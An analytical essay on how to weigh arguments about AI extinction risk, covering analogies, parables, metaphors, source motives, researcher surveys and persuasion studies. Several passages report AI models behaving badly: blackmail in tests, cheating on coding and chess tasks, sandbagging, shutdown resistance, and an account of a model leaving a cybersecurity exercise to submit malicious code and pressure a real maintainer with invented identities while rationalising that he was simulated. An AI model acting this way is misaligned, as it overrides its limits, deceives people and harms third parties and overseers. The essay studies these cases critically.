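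Children, unlike AI models, are born with inclinations that an upbringing can build on. S.K. notes that humans evolved to live in tribes and to want to do what the group approves of. An AI model does learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which may partly substitute for those inclinations. The example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an upbringing predicts what people will call wrong better than it predicts what they will do. The medieval Church condemned lending at interest, yet many merchants who accepted its teaching made such loans anyway and hid the interest in the exchange rate between two currencies. S.K. makes the same point about cultures that condemn extramarital sex.

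Barnett and colleagues use the comparison with cars and planes to dispute a different claim in the book, that people will get only one try at making a superhuman AI safe. They say that engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing them, observing the faults and correcting them, and that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable in the same way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The language models are better evidence than the cars and planes because they are AI. Both examples rely on failures being survivable and on engineers being able to tell whether a correction worked.

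The second condition has sometimes failed even with cars. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI models that recognise tests create the same difficulty, and researchers have no safe real-world setting in which to check for the failure that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

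Their third comparison is with Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily and far too weak to take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle range, where people will be able to observe problems and correct them. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines AI going from helpless to dominant in one leap. But people can correct problems in the middle range only if the systems reveal their faults. Microsoft's faults come out partly because its employees can resign, talk to journalists and testify in court. An AI system might have reason to behave well until it was stronger. Hiding such a plan takes skill, so people would probably catch some of the clumsier attempts, and the middle range should provide some warning. How useful that warning is depends on how long the range lasts and whether companies act on what they see. S.K. answers with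 *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain notices the trouble late, but a fictional company can't show how likely real ones are to make that mistake.

### Parables as thought experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares use invented cases as well as real ones. By Barnett and colleagues' count, the chapter on why AI would acquire unwanted desires has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens watching the Earth, and over 1,400 on an imaginary company and its AI, Mink. In an appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that AI might become more capable slowly with an analogy about dragons. They suggest that if people tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how fast the dragons matured, because the adults would "look at each other and nod and then roast you".

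Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed at which they mature affects how safe people can make them. This is a fair complaint about evidence, since nobody can observe a connection in an imaginary case and then apply it to AI. But some imaginary cases in physics and philosophy have taught people a great deal.

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, argues in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2004) and earlier papers that a thought experiment is an argument with picturesque details, and that it justifies its conclusion only as well as the argument would without them. Galileo, for example, asked his readers to suppose that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, and to imagine tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down. But the two together weigh more than either, so they should also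 fall faster than the heavy stone alone. The supposition leads to a contradiction, which readers can see without picturing the stones.

Several philosophers disagree with Norton. James Robert Brown thinks that a few thought experiments, including Galileo's, give people direct insight into laws of nature. Tamar Gendler argues that someone who imagines Galileo's stones draws on practical knowledge that a list of premises would leave unused. Michael Bishop points out that Einstein and Bohr drew opposite conclusions from the same imaginary box containing a clock, so the thought experiment can't be identical with either man's argument. Norton replies that people can often imagine a rival case with the opposite outcome, and that the only way to decide which to trust is to examine the assumptions. Even if Gendler is right about how people gain insight, a reader who doubts a parable's conclusion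 still has to examine its assumptions.

The dragon parable seems to need these assumptions:

1. Adult dragons will be strong enough to overcome their keepers.
2. They will want to do so and be able to act together.
3. Nothing the keepers do while the dragons are young will change this.

The parable was supposed to establish line 3. People who want slow progress hope it might give the keepers time to do something useful. One could as easily imagine villagers who breed only the gentlest dragons for a hundred generations and end up with animals that guard the sheep. The parable does make clear that slowness has no value unless people use the time.

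Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's friendly words are weak evidence about its aims, because its makers trained it until it produced them. Their critics, Barnett and colleagues, answer with a parable about a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. They argue that one could be just as doubtful about the cookies, since poisoners might bring cookies too. People are right to eat the cookies, but they trust the coworker because they have long experience of how rarely office workers poison one another, and nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AI. The coworker also wasn't trained by trial and error to bring cookies. If training would produce friendly words whatever the AI's aims, those words are about as likely to come from an AI with bad aims as from one with good aims, which means their likelihood ratio is near 1. Barnett and colleagues are still right that such words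 are no reason to suspect malice.

### Metaphors of a single word

Some comparisons take only one word, which makes the relation behind them harder to find. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested how such words influence readers. They gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Some read a version that described crime as a "beast", and others read one that described it as a "virus", with the same statistics. In one experiment, 71% of the "beast" group wanted stronger law enforcement, compared with 54% of the "virus" group. When asked what had influenced them, very few people mentioned the metaphor.

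Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) tried to repeat this result in four experiments with the Addison report, adding versions without a metaphor, and found that the choice of metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that public opinion on crime had shifted, which changed what the original questions measured, and they found the effect again in new experiments. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) pooled earlier studies and found that the average advantage of metaphorical over literal messages was a correlation of about 0.07, less than half the 0.17 for stories. A single word probably has some influence on some readers, but these findings don't justify assuming that calling an AI model a "tool" or a "monster" decides what the public thinks of it.

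Arguing about a word can also distract from what matters. Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by chatbots, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and antisemitic outbursts, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human vices. S.K. answers that human drives would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide. S.K. is right that the danger is the same whichever adjective fits. It depends on how often a model behaves in these ways and how much damage it could do.

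### Apes, sign language and scheming

Words for mental states raise a further difficulty because they explain behaviour as well as describe it. Someone who writes that a model "schemed" is also attributing a motive to it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research that uses such words too freely. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want from the system.

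They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Observers were thrilled, but they hadn't worked out how often two signs would make sense together by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, and he recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed trainers prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" of 16 signs was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange.

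Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on AI. In one anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the anecdote seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers and the models did so, as one would expect of a model that follows instructions. In another study, the model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games against a chess program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that figure as evidence of cheating, but object that the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

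Their criticism of mental language includes a useful exercise in which the reader keeps the form of a conflict but changes its setting. Suppose a model is told to finish a set of problems and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on with the problems. A researcher might report that it resists shutdown. Now suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them. The conflict has the same form, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity. The comparison helps a reader see how much of the alarm comes from the setting. Some of the alarm remains, because the off switch is disabled even if the model disabled it out of confusion.

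The comparison with apes is itself an analogy about how enthusiasm, vague criteria and missing controls lead researchers to see abilities that aren't there. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI, unlike chimpanzees, improves quickly. This difference doesn't excuse careless methods, because the analogy is about the researchers, not the animals. But it does mean that the failure with apes is no reason to conclude that AI scheming will come to nothing, and Summerfield and colleagues say they consider the risk serious.

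Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate several objections. The first is that weak evidence should count for more when the possible harm is catastrophic. They answer that the importance of a question shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence. That is right about belief, though the size of the possible harm can still affect which precautions are worth taking. Another objection is that models sometimes write down a plan to deceive in their chain of thought, the working they produce before an answer. They consider this suggestive, but note that the written working may reflect only part of what produces the answer. To the objection that a model able to scheme is dangerous whatever its inclinations, they reply that if a model is fully compliant, people can tell it what to do, which their own institute had a chance to test a year later.

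### What to ask about a striking incident

In July 2026 AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise in which AI models had to find protected data in a simulated network. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, and invented online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, found no resulting real-world harm. A writer could easily make this sound like the start of a machine uprising or like a fault in a laboratory's settings. To judge such accounts, it helps to ask whether the behaviour was prompted, how often it occurred, and what a control condition showed.

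Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately given it internet access, had switched off the developer's misuse filters, and hadn't told it to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the exercise had no solution within its intended scope. The prompt doesn't explain every case, because in other runs the model had the instructions it needed and still went outside the exercise.

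AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The tenth was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were none in the 44 runs with other models. With only 43 runs, the underlying rate for Mythos 5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. That range assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later ones found and used. These figures don't estimate the rate in ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people set a model a hacking challenge.

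*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, provided the first control condition. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and they edited that summary to see what would change the outcome.

| What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
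|---|---|
| Added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise | Continued the attack in every sample |
| Added the 16 pieces of information and an explicit instruction not to attack | Continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples |
| Added about four or more pieces of information, then asked about the attack instead of resuming the task | Usually answered that it would harm a real person and was out of scope |

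Telling the model who would suffer had no visible effect on what it did, while an explicit prohibition stopped it most of the time. That partly supports the point about compliant models, but a 12% failure rate after a direct order is far from full compliance. The result in the last row of the table resembles the behaviour of the merchants who condemned interest and charged it. Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued the attack in conditions where they would say, if asked, that it would harm someone.

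Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in between 0% and 8%. All the models faced the same challenges, so the set-up alone can't explain the results. Each challenge began with a record of failed attempts, which made the models more likely to try a route outside the rules, so the 60% is not a rate for everyday use.

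Mythos 5.1, a later version, did the same in 0.3% of runs. This improvement may come from the same kind of process that made planes safe, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often if it took the situation to be real, since it stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

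Järviniemi and colleagues also use a mental term in their investigation. They suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning" when it wrote, in the original incident, that the maintainer was a simulated character. They listed 15 clearly invalid justifications for that claim. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is just as likely if the maintainer is a human who uses one. Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than any other model they compared, including less capable ones from the same company, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed it to continue.

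Part of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that the maintainer was real, so almost any mistake about the question would point towards a simulation. But Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often the longer it worked on the task, although the evidence for that had not improved, which counts against this explanation. A better control would be a task that the model could complete only if the other person were real. If it still mistook real people for simulated ones, it would simply be bad at recognising real people, but if it began to mistake simulated people for real ones, the word "motivated" would be justified.

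## Motives and authority as reasons to believe or doubt

People who hear an alarming or reassuring claim about AI often ask what the speaker stands to gain. The question is fair, because most readers can't inspect an unreleased model and have to decide whose word to take. A speaker's motive can make their word worthless as evidence, but the claim may still be true.

### How much a speaker's word is worth

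In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model a witness who may or may not be reliable. In the simplest version, a reliable witness makes a claim only if it is true, and an unreliable one makes it with a fixed probability whether or not it is true. If r is the probability that the witness is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable witness would make the claim, the likelihood ratio of the testimony is:

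(r + (1 − r) × a) ÷ ((1 − r) × a)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (an invented figure) that a company's new AI model can break into most banks' computers, and then someone at the company says it can.

| Who says it | Chance that the speaker is reliable | Chance that an unreliable speaker would say it | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sales director who would say it regardless | 0% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
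| A sales director who may be honest | 50% | 100% | 2 | 33% |
| An engineer who will lose a bonus for saying it | 50% | 5% | 21 | 84% |

The director in the first row would say the same thing whatever the model could do, so his statement gives the reader no reason to move from 20%. A reader who began at 70% because of other evidence should stay there too. The statement would lower the estimate only if he were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true. That is possible, since a company with a weak product may have more reason to boast, but a critic would need evidence for it.

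The engineer's word is stronger evidence because few people invent a story that costs them money. The same cost discourages engineers from speaking up, so their silence is weaker evidence that there is no danger. If only one engineer in ten would report a real danger, a reader who thought the danger 20% likely would lower that estimate to about 18% after one engineer stayed silent.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Adam Corner applied this approach to everyday arguments in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009). The approach predicts that a reliable source adds more to a strong reason than to a weak one, and people's judgements followed that pattern in two experiments.

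### When attacking the speaker is a fallacy

Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is the ad hominem fallacy. Suppose the sales director hands over the code that the model used against a copy of a bank's network. Other people can run the code, and the director's bonus has no effect on whether it works. His motive is still a reason to ask what he may have left out, such as forty networks that the model failed to enter. A critic can also fault a person and still answer their arguments. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Scott Alexander called the psychologist's writing on AI "dishonorable" but also set out to answer his arguments.

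The genetic fallacy is to conclude that a belief is false because of how people came to hold it. A person who fears AI because of *The Terminator* may still be right by luck. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes close to the fallacy when it calls the risk "nonsense with no basis in fact" and immediately asks why people say it. Its answer, that fear of AI is the latest in a series of mistaken panics, gives readers a historical record to check. But a writer has to show that a belief is wrong before explaining why people hold it is useful.

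The origin of a belief matters to anyone who treats its popularity as evidence. If people would have come to fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, the number who fear it provides almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### The claim that extinction warnings are a sales pitch

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several writers argued that warnings of extinction benefit the companies that build AI, though they described the benefit differently.

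Some called the warnings hype. In a Fortune commentary, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that buyers will assume a machine able to end civilisation can also handle their email. The argument predates Coxon's post. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant making the same point about OpenAI.

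Intercept columnist Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction lets executives avoid discussing the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum.

A third group suspects regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep rivals out. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) contends that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) combines two of these complaints, arguing that the industry's extinction story misdirects both opposition and regulation.

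These accusations don't require anyone to be lying. Serazio writes that the warnings are part of the sell "intentional or not", and that the risks can be real too. Lennard makes her case regardless of what the executives believe. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger are sincere. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. A day later the same magazine published Leigh Phillips's reply, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Both claims in that title can be true, because a true warning can also help to sell a product. Showing that a warning helps sales therefore doesn't settle whether it is true.

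Seymour also makes an argument that doesn't depend on AI companies' commercial motives. He says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that researchers who ascribe goals to it are only describing regular patterns in its output. This is a serious objection to careless talk about what models want, but a model could do the same damage whether or not it has goals in Seymour's sense.

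The hype version does make a prediction that readers can test. In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport mocks the warnings by imagining Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Catching fire doesn't make a truck more useful, but skill at hacking makes an AI model more useful as well as more dangerous, so companies can advertise that kind of danger. But a warning that nobody knows how to control the model reveals a defect, and Hubinger gave that kind of warning when he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet.

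If the warnings were mainly hype, executives should also sound more frightened in public than in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon reports the opposite, that many of them tone down their language for the press. His assurance in the same post that "this is not a marketing stunt" is not evidence by itself, since a marketer would say so too.

The best evidence about regulatory capture is what the companies ask for. One clue is the employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which sought ways to slow frontier development. A limit on the most advanced systems would first restrict the companies that build them, which counts against capture, but it might still protect those companies if it stopped others from catching up. The employees asked for tools and didn't say what the rules should be, so their statement fits either reading. A request for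 a licence that only a company with billions of dollars could obtain would be much stronger evidence of capture.

Survey experiments can test whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied about 10,800 British and American participants and showed some of them such warnings. The warnings raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Politicians and newspapers, which have limited time and space, might still respond differently.

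### Alexander's reply

In October, Alexander (2026) called all of these stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He helped write *AI 2027* and so has a side in the dispute, but he gives reasons that anyone can check.

He begins with experts outside the companies, who he says are just as concerned as those inside. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparable. He adds Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton has been unaffiliated only since 2023, when he left Google to speak about the danger. He also cites people who made sacrifices when they left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although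 this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Such people greatly weaken the idea that company profits explain the concern, because a reader can disregard every statement by a current employee and still find many worried experts. But saying they are "just as concerned" goes further than the evidence. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. Twenty-five hand-picked interviews can't settle how large that difference is. People who have left AI companies are also a selected group, because those who leave unworried about extinction rarely say so publicly.

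Alexander next argues that company leaders held these views before they had companies. His main example is Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei took part in a 62-page discussion of the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked on a podcast about getting AI developers to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who gave OpenAI's executives a presentation proposing a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise money and win. Amodei can hardly have invented the fear in 2013 to sell a product that Anthropic released a decade later, and a presentation to colleagues would have been a poor way to advertise.

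The same history also gives a reason to doubt the warnings. If people who already feared AI went on to found AI companies, it is no surprise that the founders are afraid. Seymour notes in a Jacobin essay that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. Amodei's record is good evidence of his sincerity, but it also means that his belief didn't come from building AI. The fear of people who make AI is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because worried people would have entered the field whether or not their worries were correct.

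This selection also works in the other direction, since some people who think AI is too dangerous to build refuse to work on it, and people who think it's harmless join for the pay or the science. To avoid this problem, a reader can look for people who changed their minds after joining. Hinton and Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before they began to campaign about extinction, so an early fear of AI doesn't explain their careers. But these are only two cases, and a fair count would include researchers who became less worried as they learned more.

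Alexander also argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Frightening the public invites regulation, and Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. This is evidence against an industry-wide plan to raise share prices, but weaker evidence against a plan by a single company to look more responsible than its rivals or to recruit worried researchers. Companies also sometimes adopt bad plans, and the argument doesn't address Serazio's version, in which nobody plans anything. Alexander refutes the conspiracy well, but the essays in Fortune, The Intercept and Jacobin mostly make the weaker claim that the warnings are convenient.

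### Motives for playing down the risk

Sceptics have interests too. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts from the weeks around Coxon's resignation and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI, such as calling them a "doomer cult". All nine rose sharply after the resignation. Johnston traces much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that the industry supports, including Leading the Future. He concedes that groups warning about AI are also well funded, and that some of the busiest critics have no known ties to the industry.

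The sharp rise is weak evidence of coordination, because independent critics would also have reacted to the biggest AI story of the year. Johnston searched for hostile posts and then looked at who wrote them. This method can identify funded critics but can't show what share of all scepticism they account for. The financial ties matter when a funded account asks readers to trust its word that AI is safe, but they have no bearing on Andrew Sharp's points about launch procedures and bank backups.

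Alexander mentions in an aside that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander's defence of Amodei applies to LeCun too. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against fears of an AI takeover in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), years before LeCun founded that company, though he worked for Facebook at the time.

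Reputation is also a motive to consider. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic, describes how AI researchers gained a bad reputation by promising too much before the "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. Academics afterwards became wary of speculating, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about distant dangers whether or not they think the dangers are real. Researchers who specialise in AI safety have the opposite incentive, because their grants and standing depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

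### What surveys of AI researchers asked

The survey that Alexander cites comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, presents the 2024 round. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. Both rounds asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

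AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the question. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for such an outcome, both at any time and within 100 years, but 10% when the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the researchers' answers show the conjunction fallacy. Alexander reports that over half of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10%. Because one version already had a 10% median in 2023, a reader would need to know which version he means before treating his figure as a doubling.

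The phrase "severe disempowerment" also covers disasters that people would survive. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that some respondents had such outcomes in mind, so a headline about a "5% risk of extinction" overstates what they said. The numerical format may matter even more. In another group's study, people who saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X" gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that a person who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

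Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and roughly half of them put the risk at 5% or more. In the most extreme case, where every non-respondent thought the risk negligible, the share among everyone contacted would be under 10%. AI Impacts tried to make such a skewed sample unlikely by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying people to respond. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else, which is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the figure.

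If people who could barely remember thinking about the question gave the same median as the whole group, that median may reflect technical knowledge less than a general sense that the risk is small but real. Respondents who had thought about the question a great deal gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

Self-selection can have much larger effects when organisers do nothing to limit it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The question and answer format differed slightly, and the audience weren't all experts, but people who attend a talk about AI risk are plainly not representative of any wider population.

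The surveys are most useful for refuting the claim that hardly anyone who works in AI takes the danger seriously. AI Impacts itself warns that individual forecasts are unreliable, because they vary so widely that most must be far off.

### When agreement among experts adds evidence

Two days after Coxon's post, Zeteo listed nine AI experts who were warning of catastrophe. Nine experts are much stronger evidence than one if each reached the conclusion separately. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 1% chance, and each expert's statement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the nine are independent, the combined ratio is 512 and the probability rises to about 84%. If all nine are repeating the same report, the combined ratio is still 2 and the probability rises to only about 2%.

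Experts' opinions are only partly independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view separately. Researchers at the same few companies read the same papers, see the same internal tests and talk to one another. Repeated statements by one person add even less. In Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, says he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He had earlier put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at 50/50, so only the timing is new. Agreement among sceptics should be discounted in the same way when they rely on the same few essays.

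Experts' agreement is strongest as evidence when each could have reached a different conclusion and they relied on different evidence. If a cryptographer, a bank's security chief and an AI researcher separately examined a model and all judged it able to break into the bank, their agreement would be stronger evidence than that of three researchers from the model's developer. Each would also be speaking within their own expertise. AI researchers have authority on how training shapes a model's behaviour, but much less on whether governments would act in time or a damaged economy would recover. A probability of extinction depends on all of these.

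## How readers judge arguments about AI risk

Researchers have shown people arguments about AI risk and recorded which ones changed people's minds. The results give readers little reason to trust an argument because it feels convincing. Related experiments help explain why and suggest a few habits that improve readers' judgement.

### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person gave a p(doom), the probability that advanced AI will drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again.

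One of the arguments was a control. The researchers introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was rated third most compelling, though the differences were small because all the average ratings fell between 2 and 3. Some people may have rated whether the claim about music was true without checking whether it supported the conclusion.

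The music argument did worse at raising p(doom), ranking third from bottom. Even the real arguments had little effect. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, and the real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Some of the movement was probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, perhaps because they couldn't find the same spot twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

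Counterarguments seemed to matter more. In the small first round, the researchers listed some under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the researchers left the counterarguments out of later rounds, estimates rose overall. They didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed. It could also have been reasonable for people to lower their estimates, if the counterarguments were better than the arguments. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply. If estimates then rose again, people might just be siding with whatever they had read last.

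The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, was the least effective at raising p(doom). It gave 5% as an example of an expert estimate of the probability of extinction, but participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Participants who started above 5% and trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimates.

### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026 an audience at Harvard heard a much fuller case. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions afterward.

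*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports survey results from 89 of the roughly 180 people at the event, who responded both before and after it. Their mean estimate of the existential risk from AI, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change varied with how much they said they already knew about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

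| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers would change their views most if the talk gave them good reasons they hadn't heard before, but also if it was merely well told and they didn't know the replies. The experts' 20% is two people out of ten, which is too few to show which explanation is right. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just been surprised may have remembered knowing less than they did.

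Soares and Kestin wrote the study, so the speaker helped assess his own talk. They acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern, although the survey was anonymous. They had no comparison group, such as a similar audience listening to a sceptic, and an equally good sceptical speaker might have moved newcomers 12 points the other way.

The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. This means that the observed result, 29 rises among 35 changed answers, is 3,734 times as likely if rises had the probability that best fits the data as it is if rises and falls were equally likely. The ratio is strong evidence that estimates rose more often than chance would explain, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

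### Messages chosen for their appeal

Campaigners who test messages usually want to know what will move people to act, so readers shouldn't treat their results as a ranking of dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

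In an October 2025 survey, messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Respondents always had to reject something, so a low score shows that people preferred the alternatives, not that the message had no effect. The survey also predates Jacob Coxon's resignation post by eleven months.

Trippenbach and colleagues consider the existential risk real but recommend campaigning on jobs and relationships, hoping to build support for rules that would also reduce the larger risk. This may be sensible politics, but it means readers can't assume that campaigners talk most about what they fear most. The same goes for a company that tests several reassuring slogans and publishes the most popular one.

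Reports of real events may persuade people more than warnings do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions while listening. In July, a script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the script fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect, and many participants were horrified.

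That response makes some sense, because an actual escape is harder to dismiss than the opinion of someone with a product to sell. But the researchers also changed other parts of the script, and they published no figures. They tested a script in favour of rapid AI development as well, and found that people doubted its promises about health, food and the economy. The researchers themselves called that script's arguments weak, so its failure doesn't show how a better optimistic script would have done.

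### Does being right help a persuader?

These tests can't show whether true conclusions are more persuasive, because nobody yet knows whether AI will cause human extinction. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers by telling the same chatbot to argue for a true claim or a false one and comparing how persuasive the arguments are.

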